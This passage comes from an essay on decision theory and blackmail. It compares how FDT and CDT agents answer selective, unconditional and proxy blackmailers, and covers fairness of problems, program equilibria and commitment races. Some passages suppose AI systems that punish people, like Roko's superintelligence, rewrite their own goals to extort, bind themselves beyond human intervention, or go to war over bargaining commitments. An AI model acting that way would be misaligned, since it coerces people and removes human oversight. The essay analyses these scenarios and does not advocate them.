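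But the driver is very good at telling who will pay. In Roko's story, a person in 2010 has to predict a superintelligence that nobody has built. Whether they expect punishment depends on how they respond to an argument on a website, and they would expect the same whatever the AI eventually did. The predictor who looks only at eye colour is similar. The AI's choice has no effect on the prediction, so it gains nothing by torturing anyone, including people who would have given in. This objection holds even if the AI knows nothing about its victims and nobody has a policy of refusing.

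The objection is strong, but it doesn't prove that the AI's choice and the human's guess are completely independent. If torture took almost none of the AI's resources, even a very weak dependence might matter. But anyone relying on such a weak dependence also has to consider other possible AIs, including some that would punish people for helping the first one. These AIs have the same role as No-mega, and without evidence about which AI is more likely, the threats give no clear reason to do anything.

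An AI's behavior also depends on the decision theory it starts with. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, an AI that starts as a CDT agent has reason to adopt FDT-like policies only to influence predictions people make after that point, so it would not start punishing people for what they did before it existed. An AI whose designers gave it an updateless theory from the start might reason differently.

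The argument that refusing to pay removes the incentive for blackmail is less secure than Yudkowsky's remark about rational agents suggests. In a comment on *an argument against indirect normativity*, he wrote that a remote attacker could use blackmail to take over an AI that lacked a "no-blackmail equilibrium", and that nobody yet knew how to describe one. He added that CDT agents faced the same danger if others could make believable commitments.

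The reply also requires the threatener to know something about its targets. A future AI might have only a few old messages from which to guess how someone long dead would have reacted to a threat. Consider a threatener that can't tell individuals apart and knows only the share *s* of people who give in. It gains $1,000 from each person who does, and carrying out the threat against each refuser costs it $100. Threatening everybody is profitable if

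$1,000 × *s* > $100 × (1 − *s*),

which is true whenever more than one person in 11 gives in. If 20% of people pay, the threatener goes after the other 80% as well, and none of them gains any protection from being a refuser.

Widespread refusal would still deter the threatener, which would leave everyone alone if fewer than about 9% of people gave in. But one person's policy hardly changes that share, so an FDT agent can count on deterring the threatener only if many other people decide by the same computation and so reach the same answer. If most people give in for their own reasons, an FDT agent gives in too, as long as the demand is smaller than the harm.

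## Blackmailers who threaten whatever the target would do

A blackmailer who can't tell her targets apart has to threaten all of them or none, so a single target gains little by being disposed to refuse. A blackmailer who can tell them apart may therefore do better by giving up that ability. Giving it up is the main way to exploit an FDT agent.

An unconditional blackmailer threatens people whatever she would have predicted about them, and she carries out the threat against anyone who doesn't pay. In an FDT agent's diagram of this case, what its function returns on seeing a letter doesn't affect whether a letter comes. When the agent imagines refusing, the letter is still there and it loses $1,000,000, so it pays the $1,000, just as a CDT agent would.

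The table compares four blackmailers who follow different rules. Each demands $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage, and any predictions they make are perfect.

| Blackmailer | Loss if the target's policy is to pay | Loss if the target's policy is to refuse | What an FDT agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective: threatens only people she predicts will pay | $1,000 | $0 | Refuses |
| Unconditional: threatens everyone | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays |
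| Contrary: threatens only people she predicts will refuse | $0 | $1,000,000 | Is disposed to pay, and never gets a letter |
| Hostile to FDT: exposes every FDT user, whether or not they pay | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | Keeps its $1,000, but loses the million anyway |

The selective blackmailer is the one from Mechanical Blackmail. The contrary blackmailer never collects any money, because she writes only to people who won't pay, but someone might follow her rule to make refusers worse off. People disposed to pay her lose nothing, since she never writes to them. The blackmailer who is hostile to FDT reads her target's source code and checks only whether it implements FDT. No answer protects the agent from her, because her decision doesn't depend on its answers.

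Threatening everyone combines the selective and contrary rules. The blackmailer gets her money from payers, and paying is the better policy because she also threatens refusers. But if she exposes herself along with her target, as in Mechanical Blackmail, every threat to a refuser costs her $1,000,000 and earns her nothing, so she needs some other reason to make those threats.

A CDT agent pays whenever a letter arrives. It ends up $1,000 worse off than an FDT agent against the selective blackmailer, but does equally well against the unconditional and contrary blackmailers. An agent that never pays does as well as an FDT agent against the selective blackmailer but loses $1,000,000 against each of the other two.

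Schwarz would protect a target by changing its goals instead of its decision theory. He suggests a CDT agent with a vengeful streak, which would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than give in. Selective blackmailers would leave such an agent alone, and so would anyone who punishes only FDT users. But unless its desire for revenge allows exceptions, the agent also refuses the unconditional blackmailer and loses $1,000,000, whereas an FDT agent loses $1,000. The agent may think revenge is worth the money, but its builder may disagree. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected in 2022 that adding goals abandons the distinction between what an agent wants and how it tries to get it.

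### How a selective blackmailer could become unconditional

A selective blackmailer makes nothing from FDT agents, while an unconditional one makes $1,000 from each. A selective blackmailer can try to become unconditional in at least three ways.

A blackmailer can make money from FDT agents by throwing away information that helps him predict who would pay. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn discusses a blackmailer who threatens one person every year and has only a one in a googol chance of picking someone who would refuse (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros). An FDT agent refuses him. If he drew a name from a hat instead, refusers would be as likely to be threatened as payers, so an FDT agent would pay.

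She can also automate the blackmail, for example with a program that writes to everyone on a list and publishes the secrets of those who don't pay. Once it is running, she can't stop it or make it skip the people who would refuse.

Finally, she can change her own goals so that she enjoys exposing people enough to do it for its own sake. Software might do this by editing itself, while a person might have to nurse a grudge or hire someone who already has one. The target also has to be able to see the change, or it won't persuade them to pay.

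None of these methods is safe for the blackmailer unless she already knows a lot about her targets. Suppose she faces the costs in Mechanical Blackmail and her machine threatens 1,000 people. If only one refuses, she collects $999,000 from the others and loses $1,000,000. She should build the machine only if she is confident that almost everyone on the list will pay. She might be confident because she knows that they follow FDT and that FDT agents pay unconditional blackmailers.

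### Threats by proxy

That confidence is a prediction about the target, and FDT's defenders base their reply on it. In a LessWrong discussion, one of them used the term "threat-by-proxy" for changing one's own goals to extort money, and said that FDT agents ignore such threats. The term also fits the machine and the discarded information.

The reasoning is the same as for Mechanical Blackmail, but it applies to the earlier decision to build the machine. The machine sends threats regardless of what its targets would do, but its builder considered their responses when she decided whether to build it. An FDT agent that receives a threat therefore refuses to pay, because a builder who foresaw the refusal would not have built the machine.

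An FDT agent may therefore treat two identical threats differently. Suppose two copies of the same program each demand $1,000 and will publish the agent's secrets unless the agent pays. An extortionist wrote one, while the other is a billing program that acquired the same code through a freak error. A CDT agent pays both. An FDT agent that can tell them apart refuses the extortionist's program but pays the faulty one, because the error didn't happen as a result of anyone predicting that the agent would pay.

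The LessWrong post *ldt and everything else can be irrational* discusses a similar case. "LDT" stands for logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT and UDT. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a way to split $10, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Here the proposer is a rock with "$9" written on it, which always demands $9. An LDT agent accepts the remaining $1 from a natural rock, since it would get nothing by refusing and a rock can't be deterred. But it resists a person who decides to behave like the rock or builds a robot to do so. One commenter estimated that a manufactured rock would average slightly less than $5 against an LDT agent, while a natural one would get $9.

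The reply is good, but it assumes that the builder would have been deterred, which requires her to work out how the agent responds to proxies before she builds anything. Suppose she has read that FDT agents pay unconditional blackmailers but doesn't know that they make an exception for proxies. She builds the machine, and the agent refuses and loses $1,000,000. The break-even rule applies to mistakes like hers. At these stakes, refusing proxies is the better policy only if people build machines to threaten refusers less than a thousandth as often as they build them to threaten payers.

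A blackmailer might also decide to build her machine regardless of how she predicts the target would respond to machines. If she really would have built it to threaten a known refuser, her conduct doesn't depend on the target, and an FDT agent pays. But if she adopted this attitude because she expected it to work, the attitude is another proxy, and the agent refuses. Whoever fixes a policy first seems to have the advantage, so both sides have a reason to hurry.

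### How many imitators make refusal worthwhile

Some threats do not depend on the target at any stage. Examples are the faulty billing program and a demand from someone who always hated the target and would have exposed him anyway. An FDT agent that can recognize these threats should pay. Deciding what to do is harder when the agent can't tell them from proxies.

Suppose that *n* natural unconditional blackmailers will threaten the target whatever its policy is. If it is known to pay, *s* imitators will turn themselves into unconditional blackmailers and threaten it as well. Each threat concerns a different secret, with the usual stakes. A payer loses (*n* + *s*) × $1,000. A refuser never hears from the imitators but loses *n* × $1,000,000 to the natural blackmailers. Refusing is therefore better when

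(*n* + *s*) × $1,000 > *n* × $1,000,000, or *s* > 999*n*.

With one natural blackmailer and 100 imitators, a payer loses $101,000 and a refuser loses $1,000,000, so the agent should pay all of them. The two policies cost the same with 999 imitators, and refusing is $1,000 cheaper with 1,000 imitators.

This is the break-even rule again, with the natural blackmailers' share of all those who would threaten a payer as the error rate.

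So an FDT agent that refuses threats by proxy can still be exploited if it can't recognize a proxy. It will pay imitators as long as there are no more than 999 of them for each natural blackmailer, and together they can take up to $999,000 from it for every natural blackmailer it expects to meet. Contrary blackmailers strengthen the case for paying, since each one costs a refuser $1,000,000 and a payer nothing. Each one therefore raises the number of imitators needed to justify refusing by 1,000.

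The limit depends heavily on the size of the demand. For a harm *D* and a demand *d*, refusing is better when *s* > *n* × (*D*/*d* − 1). If everyone demanded $500,000 instead of $1,000, refusing would be better with just two imitators for each natural blackmailer. Imitators who want an FDT agent to keep paying should therefore ask for small amounts.

The number of imitators also depends on what imitation costs. If building a convincing machine costs $1,200 and each machine can threaten only one person, nobody will build one to collect $1,000. The agent can then pay natural blackmailers without attracting imitators. If the machine costs $10, or if one machine can threaten a whole city, there may be thousands of imitators. An FDT agent has most reason to refuse small demands that anyone could copy cheaply.

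An agent that refuses can't count its imitators, because they never approach it. It can learn more by comparing how many threats known payers and known refusers receive. At these stakes, refusing is better if payers receive more than 1,000 times as many threats as refusers.

### Recognizing a natural blackmailer

An agent that could always tell natural blackmailers from imitators would pay the *n* natural ones and refuse the imitators, who would then stay away. With one natural blackmailer and 1,000 potential imitators, it would lose only $1,000. An agent that couldn't tell them apart would lose $1,000,000 by refusing everyone or $1,001,000 by paying everyone.

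Where the money goes and when the motive arose can both help show whether a threat was set up to extract payment. An extortionist builds a machine that pays its builder, whereas a fault in a billing program is unlikely to send the fees to anyone who could have planned it. Similarly, if a man hated the target for years before he had any prospect of getting money out of him, he probably didn't acquire the hatred for that purpose.

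The target can also consider how easily someone could fake the evidence. A blackmailer's claim that she deleted her notes on the target is very weak evidence, because she may have kept a copy or remember what they contained. A history of exposing known refusers is better evidence, though it may be partly for show, like the fines in counterfactual blackmail.

Imitators have reason to destroy any evidence of how they became unconditional. One defender of these theories expects that other agents would willingly damage their own minds and hide the traces if that let them take an FDT agent's money. If they hide the traces perfectly, the agent receives the same input from both kinds of blackmailer, so it has to give both the same answer, based on its estimate of how many imitators there would be.

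### A blackmailer who wants FDT agents to lose

In the LessWrong discussion where the phrase "threat-by-proxy" came up, a critic claimed that FDT was easy to exploit. The critic proposed changing one's own values so that making functional decision theorists look stupid became a goal in itself, and then blackmailing them. The blackmailer would either get what he demanded or make them suffer for refusing, which he thinks makes their theory look foolish.

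A defender answered that FDT agents ignore such changes, so there is no incentive to make them. The critic said that this doesn't help against someone who makes the change anyway. Another participant pointed out that saying you will make the change anyway, in the hope that the agent gives in, is very different from making it. The critic agreed, and claimed to have done it in a real negotiation with a self-described FDT agent. Someone asked for the details, but the critic didn't give them.

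A longer reply considered two motives the threatener might have. If he originally wanted something else, such as money, and changed his values to get it, an FDT agent is right to ignore him. If he simply values harming FDT agents, an FDT agent that believes this will pay him to stop. The participant compared this to paying someone who wants to turn metal into paperclips to leave the metal alone. By the working definition of blackmail, the second threatener is offering a trade, like the vandal who hates the car's owner.

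The critic accepted that FDT agents should pay him, and thought this supported his point. But his goals fit together less well than he suggested. If he wants FDT agents to lose as much as possible, he should prefer destroying $1,000,000 of their value to taking $1,000, and he should carry out the threat even after they pay. He is then like the blackmailer who exposes every FDT user, and paying him is pointless. Paying can stop him only if he prefers the payment, or the pleasure of seeing an FDT agent give in, to the damage he could do.

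He also said that FDT combines two decisions, whether to use FDT and what to do according to it, and that his threat depends only on the first. He advised against committing openly to one decision theory for every situation. His opponent replied that every agent already follows some procedure, even if it declines to name it. Someone could equally well punish agents that use any other theory, or agents that hide their theory behind unnecessary code.

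His opponent granted that an agent still choosing a decision theory should take such people into account. If it expected to meet someone who punishes FDT users, it might keep its old theory and imitate FDT's answers everywhere else. But then it isn't obvious what would count as using FDT. The opponent asked whether a program would count if it contained both FDT and CDT but had a switch permanently set to FDT.

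An agent that already uses FDT could also avoid punishment by changing its decision theory before an inspection. If it learned on Monday that someone would read its code on Tuesday and punish FDT users, it could switch to another theory on Monday night. FDT takes ordinary causal effects into account, so it would recommend the switch. If the inspector had already copied the code on Sunday, switching would not help.

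### What counts as a fair problem

Schwarz similarly argues that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent would be wise not to build an FDT agent if someone gives FDT users only bad and worse options while offering CDT users excellent ones. A commenter replied in 2019 that no decision theory can solve this problem, because a theory can change an agent's decisions but not the fact that the agent started out with that theory. The commenter concluded that the problem is hardly a point against FDT.

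Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded that agents can be punished for using any given decision theory. For example, a mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT. Since their main argument for FDT is that its users end up better off, they need a reason to exclude such cases. They call a problem fair if the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival.

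In the wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017), Yudkowsky defines a fair problem as one in which payoffs depend only on an agent's choices and policies, not directly on its algorithm. Giving $10 to anyone who chooses X over Y is fair, but giving it only to agents that choose X because it comes first in the alphabet is not, since an agent that chose X to get the money would receive nothing. By this definition, the selective, unconditional and contrary blackmailers pose fair problems, but the one who exposes every FDT user does not.

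*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a post critical of FDT, uses unfair cases to defend CDT. It imagines roving bands that beat up followers of FDT, and a demon that tortures only very rational people. The victims' losses don't show that they reason badly, so the losses of CDT agents may not show it either. FDT's defenders can reply, as they can in the case of thugs who beat up CDT's followers, that a CDT agent could keep the selective blackmailer away just by refusing to pay.

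But a CDT agent can't refuse without departing from CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that saying agents can't control which decision procedure they use is different from saying they can't control what they do. The distinction is reasonable in everyday life, but harder to apply to an agent that follows its theory exactly, because the theory and the situation together determine what it does.

They point out a technical difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while agents with other theories may win. In a blackmail version, the blackmailer sends everyone a letter, asks the copy how it would respond, and does $1,000,000 of damage to anyone who gives the same answer. Whether FDT's output is "refuse" or "pay", the copy gives the same answer as the FDT agent, so the agent suffers the damage. A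 CDT agent that knows the copy refuses can avoid the damage by paying.

The blackmailer's rule seems to satisfy the definition of fairness, because it refers only to what people do. Once the copy has refused, the rule is "anyone who refuses loses $1,000,000". Yet it is as hopeless for an FDT agent as a rule that punishes FDT by name. Yudkowsky and Soares think a CDT agent should instead face a blackmailer who has a copy of a CDT agent. But they don't know a principled way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, or whether a matching problem always exists.

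Schwarz's Procreation case raises the same difficulty. A man is sure that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. According to Schwarz, FDT tells him to have the child, because if it recommended otherwise, his father would probably not have had him. A CDT agent in his place has no child and a better life. One commenter objected that the two agents face different problems, since only the FDT agent's existence depends on what his own theory recommends. The comparison would be even if the CDT agent's father had followed CDT, but such a father would have chosen to have no children.

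Schwarz also objects, more generally, that "depends" is ambiguous in the definition of fairness. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means the kind of dependence that CDT's defenders accept, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the closed box, which the agent can no longer affect. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but calls it "a very special and peculiar reading, tailored to FDT".

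He is right that the definition doesn't give a neutral way to choose between the theories. Yudkowsky's wiki entry allows payoffs to depend on policies as well as choices, so it counts what the agent would do in situations that never arise, which is what a selective blackmailer responds to. If someone thinks a target holding a letter should consider only what it can still cause, they will say that the blackmailer's earlier prediction isn't part of the target's problem. So the two sides disagree about whether selective blackmail is fair for the same reason they disagree about whether to refuse.

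The definition still has content. It rules out rewards for using FDT as well as punishments, and CDT's defenders have no reason to object to that. It also allows the unconditional blackmailer, against whom FDT has no advantage over CDT.

A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested in 2022 that thought experiments should work like the small tests that programmers run on their code. Each decision theory would be a program that takes in a problem and returns a strategy, and each problem would be a program that takes in a strategy and returns a score. A theory passes if no other strategy would have scored higher. The test is fair because the score depends only on the strategy, not on which theory produced it. The commenter claimed that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz answered that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post. He also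 noted that FDT is still only a sketch, so nobody can yet write it as a program.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in their conclusion that they would like a simple formal test for fairness but don't have one. Even people who work on these theories disagree about particular cases. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and find out what she predicted. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* thought the problem didn't seem fair in spirit and couldn't fit it into any of the formal classes under discussion. Another thought it looked fair if one imagined a long series of such problems where the predictor could learn from the agent's earlier choices.

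The reply about threats by proxy creates a further problem for this standard. An FDT agent pays a natural unconditional blackmailer but refuses someone who became one to get the agent's money, even if the two now behave identically. The blackmailer's payoff therefore depends on how she came to make the demand as well as on what she does. So a defender of LDT said in the comments on *ldt and everything else can be irrational* that playing against an LDT agent that gives in only to natural rocks is not a fair problem.

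The author replied that if so, LDT agents shouldn't count as fair agents either, and compared the defender's position to saying that a hare is the best racer in a race for tortoises. He argued that no agent does best in every problem. An agent that rejects the natural rock's demand gets nothing when it could have had $1. If it accepts, a natural rock can get $9 from an agent like it, more than the agent could get against its own copy. The defender answered that nobody can choose to be a natural rock, and that a rock built for the purpose does no better than an LDT agent would. This is a good practical reason not to build one. But if games against LDT agents aren't fair problems, the claim that FDT does best in fair problems doesn't cover games against other agents that reason the same way.

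## The baron and the countess: when both sides can predict and commit

An FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer who adapts to its policy, but pays one who would threaten it whatever its policy. When both sides can predict and commit, each wants the other to adapt. Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, describes a simple case, based on a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI).

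Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. She can pay him for his silence or not, and he then either reveals the affair or keeps quiet. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100 units of utility, and a payment moves 10 units from her to him. The baron chooses a tactic in advance, which sets what he will do if she pays and if she doesn't. The countess knows his tactic and picks the response that loses her less utility.

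| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best answer | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |

Only the blackmail tactic earns the baron anything, so he chooses it and she pays. Since he never has to reveal the affair, it doesn't matter how much the revelation would hurt him. Armstrong points out that he could threaten to burn down his own palace as well, provided she believed he had committed to it. A commenter objected that this assumes away most of the difficulty, because it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something you would clearly rather not do.

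The scandal would hurt the baron and the countess equally, so the affair itself gives him no advantage. Another commenter noticed that the countess could pay him, then blackmail him in turn and get back more than she paid. The baron wins only because he can choose a tactic that depends on her answer, while she has to treat his tactic as fixed.

### The superior vantage point

Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The predictor in Newcomb's problem has it too. Her rule for filling the box depends on what the agent chooses, while the agent must take the rule as fixed when choosing one box or two. The countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, could rescue her if he had the same advantage over the baron. He would announce that he would shoot the baron for adopting the blackmail or blabbermouth tactic, and the baron would have to take that as fixed.

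The countess might try to make her answer depend on the baron's tactic, for example by resolving never to pay a baron who blackmails her. But if each chooses by simulating the other, the baron simulates the countess simulating the baron, and so on, and a simple program that does this never finishes.

Armstrong gives the baron a shortcut. For each of his four tactics, the baron runs the countess's program with that tactic as a given, so the program can work out her best response without simulating him. After four runs, he knows which tactic gives him the best outcome. The real countess can then run his program to discover his choice, and her calculation finishes too.

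Armstrong first took the infinite loop to show that the countess could never reach the baron's position. He later withdrew this, because only some naive programs get caught in the loop. His revised claim is that two agents can't both hold the superior position over each other, because each would have to be right that the other treats its tactic as fixed, while both were adjusting their tactics.

Yudkowsky had objected to the original claim in the comments, saying that the model shows only that a countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed. She could, he argued, decide not to pay whatever the baron does, without any simulation, and she need not care if the baron's program then runs forever. The rule he favoured was "respond to offers, not to threats". Armstrong replied that nobody yet had an algorithm that reliably did this, so if a countess who can be blackmailed is badly designed,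 so is every agent that people know how to build.

Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, objected to how the model describes the players. He thought each player should be an algorithm that responds to information about the other's algorithm, rather than to the other's moves. The algorithm also has to do well against every opponent it might meet, including ones that are not rational at all, such as "a random knot of wires" that happens to punish cooperation.

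Nesov added that no player can freely choose its response to every possible opponent. Suppose there are only 10 possible programs, and each gives one of two answers to each of the 10. There are 1,024 possible lists of answers, but at most 10 of them belong to a program. A designer therefore can't always take a decent program and improve its answers to one opponent at a time. Nesov suspected that many games have no single best program that would count as the rational player. If he is right, the baron can't work out whether the countess will pay just by knowing that she is rational.

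### Two equilibria and the worst outcome

The conflict is easier to see in a smaller game. The baron either threatens the countess, binding himself to reveal the affair unless she pays, or leaves her alone. The countess's policy is either to pay if threatened or to refuse. Each cell gives the baron's result first.

| | Countess would pay | Countess would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Baron threatens | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |
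| Baron doesn't threaten | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. "Threaten, pay" is one. If the baron gave up his threat, he would get 0 instead of 10, and if the countess switched to refusing, she would lose 100 instead of 10. "Don't threaten, refuse" is another. If the baron threatened, he would lose 100, and the countess can't do better than 0.

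The second equilibrium is more fragile, because the countess gains nothing from her policy if she treats the baron's silence as fixed. If there were even a small chance that he would threaten her anyway, and her policy didn't affect that chance, she would do better with a policy of paying. Game theorists who assume that people always respond in their own interest once a threat arrives therefore expect "threaten, pay". An FDT countess refuses if she thinks the baron's silence depends on her policy.

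If neither adapts to the other, the baron threatens, the countess refuses, and each loses 100. This is the worst result in the table for both, though each one's policy would have worked against an opponent who adapted.

Being good at prediction can even hurt a player here. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to learn the other's move before replying. In one of their games, a player who can't learn her opponent's move in advance earns 2, and he earns 1. If someone pays her a small fee to learn it, she always does, because knowing his move helps her whatever it is. But her opponent knows she will do this, so he switches to a move to which her best reply gives him the better result. She now earns 1 plus the fee, and he earns 2.

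Kovařík and colleagues find the same effect in threat games, where subsidised simulation removes the equilibrium that the simulating player prefers. If the countess simulates the baron, he threatens her, and she sees the threat and pays. If the baron simulates the countess, he sees that she would refuse and leaves her alone. Their analysis assumes that the simulating player then gives the best reply to what they have seen, but an FDT countess may not. She could see the threat and still refuse, because she expects the baron to have taken that into account.

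An FDT agent already acts as it would have promised to, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that this works better the more accurately its opponent can predict it. This helps a countess whose baron can predict her well. But if she can also predict him well, he can get the benefit of commitment in the same way, without making a promise.

### Letting the players read each other's code

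If misunderstandings caused the trouble, complete openness might fix it. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to study this using games in which each player submits a computer program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

Openness can work well in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. Both cooperate, and if one player submits anything else, the other's program defects. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this is fragile, since two slightly different versions of the program would defect against each other. A more robust program cooperates whenever it can find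 a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other if the maximum is high enough, even though each is looking for a proof about a program that is doing the same.

But openness adds outcomes without necessarily removing the old ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every Nash equilibrium in which the players don't randomize is also a program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that ignores the other's code and makes the equilibrium move. "Threaten, pay" therefore remains an equilibrium, because the countess can't do better than paying a baron whose program always threatens, and he has no reason to stop threatening if hers always pays. "Don't threaten, refuse" remains one by the same construction.

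Tennenholtz's main theorem covers a much wider range of outcomes. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff an opponent can hold them to when the player responds as well as possible. Under the theorem, any outcome the players could produce by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, can arise in a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least their minimax value. The baron can hold the countess to −10 by always threatening, and she can hold him to 0 by always refusing. Extortion gives him 10, which is above his minimax value, and her −10, which equals hers, so it can arise in a program equilibrium.

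Some wasteful outcomes also meet this condition. Suppose the baron threatens 55% of the time and the countess refuses one threat in 11. The affair comes out 5% of the time, the baron averages 0, and the countess averages −10. Each player's program sustains this outcome by checking the other's code. If the baron has changed his, the countess refuses every threat, and if she has changed hers, he always threatens. Neither can gain by changing programs, even though both would be at least as well off if he left her alone.

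More robust programs don't eliminate extortion either. Cooper and colleagues design programs that simulate each other instead of comparing code line by line. When the programs share a source of random numbers, they can support any achievable result that gives both players more than their minimax values. This rules out a demand for the full 10 but still allows an average transfer of 9, which leaves the countess at −9.

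In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so an open program that makes cooperation possible helps them both. The baron and the countess disagree about which equilibrium is better, and reading each other's code doesn't resolve that disagreement. This limits what experiments on the prisoner's dilemma can show about blackmail. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), for example, tests language models in games between programs and uses the prisoner's dilemma as a standard setting for studying cooperation.

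### Commitment races

A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* predicted a "precommitment arms race". The countess would bind herself to reveal the affair if the baron blackmailed her, the baron would bind himself to blackmail her regardless, and they would continue like this until one side gave way or they made each other miserable. Daniel Kokotajlo developed the idea in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), where he credits others with working on it since 2009.

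Kokotajlo discusses agents he calls consequentialists, which look only at the expected results of their actions and ignore how their options came about. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to believable threats themselves unless they are worried about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one who commits first can largely dictate what the other does. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because only the other driver can now prevent a crash. But if both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash and die.

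Who commits first depends on what each agent knew about the other when it chose, not necessarily on who chose earlier. If the baron binds himself on Monday and the countess binds herself on Tuesday without having heard about it, neither has adapted to the other, and both lose 100. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post argued that no one is ever first, because an agent's source code already determines how it will respond. On this view, the countess only discovers or reveals on Tuesday what she was always going to do. But the baron still has to find that out before he acts, so they still compete to be understood first.

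Kokotajlo thinks that becoming updateless is a particularly drastic move in such a race. A countess who follows CDT could promise to refuse the baron, but she would need separate promises to refuse the next blackmailer and to repay a driver who rescues her from the desert. If she becomes updateless, she makes all of these promises and an enormous number of others at once, including promises about threats she has never thought of. They all rest on what she believed at the time, even if she had been thinking about game theory for only five minutes.

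A perfect reasoner would not have this problem, because it would already know everything that followed from its beliefs. A real agent must decide how much to work out before it commits. More thought should lead to better commitments, but if the countess thinks hard about the baron, she may realise that he has already bound himself. If she is the kind of agent that adapts, she will then pay, so she might have been safer committing before she thought about him. Everyone would benefit if both sides thought for longer, but each can gain by stopping sooner. The pressure to stop early is stronger if others can predict her thoughts, because she can't then pretend to have committed while she goes on thinking.

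Agents that want only to protect themselves can also end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but follow different standards of fair bargaining. One standard, the Nash solution, picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The other, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.

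Suppose the first AI can gain up to 10 from a deal. The second gains 10 as long as the first takes no more than 5, and loses 2 for every unit the first takes beyond that. The Nash solution gives the first AI 5 and the second 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If the first follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, the first asks for 6.7 and the second for 10. They can't both have what they ask for, and each regards the other's request as bullying. If they have already bound themselves to punish bullies severely, they go to war.

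People make threats too, but they can seldom bind themselves for life. Kokotajlo expects this to be much easier for software, which can alter its own code. He decided to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad he had no way to hold himself to it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that a commitment may be believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI systems. It also warns that agents able to make believable promises may be able to make believable threats.

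The harm from a clash depends on how long the commitments last. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) analyses two players who repeatedly divide a sum and can pay to commit themselves to a share. If their demands are incompatible, both get nothing in that period, but they can bargain again in the next. Kokotajlo's AIs are in more danger because their commitments are permanent.

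### Would sensible agents race?

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who will "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. His example was an ultimatum game over $10. If the other player demands $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets just under $5 on average, less than an even split would have given them. Yudkowsky would respond the same way however early the other player had committed, so committing earlier gains them nothing.

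Kokotajlo largely agreed, and said this was why he had written about consequentialists in his narrow sense. An agent that responds as Yudkowsky proposes considers more than the results still open to it. But Kokotajlo was not confident that the AIs people build will reason this way. Most experts asked for a theory of rational choice would offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory, and an AI could adopt one of these and commit itself before it found anything better. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions early tests of whether AI models are willing to make commitments. The tests are part of the center's work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

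Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem since 2009, and everyone he knew of had got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory. He thought the answer might just be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as they can, with some trading along the way. Yudkowsky accepted that he could not solve a basic problem, and said he had only been describing what a solution should look like.

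His reply also assumes that the other player will notice that an unfair demand won't benefit them. Another participant argued that the other player might reason as Yudkowsky does and conclude that softening a demand to avoid conflict would give up bargaining power. Someone who committed for this reason may later do harm that brings no benefit. Calling them an idiot would be a mistake, because the commitment may have been a good bet when they made it.

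### Updateless agents with different priors

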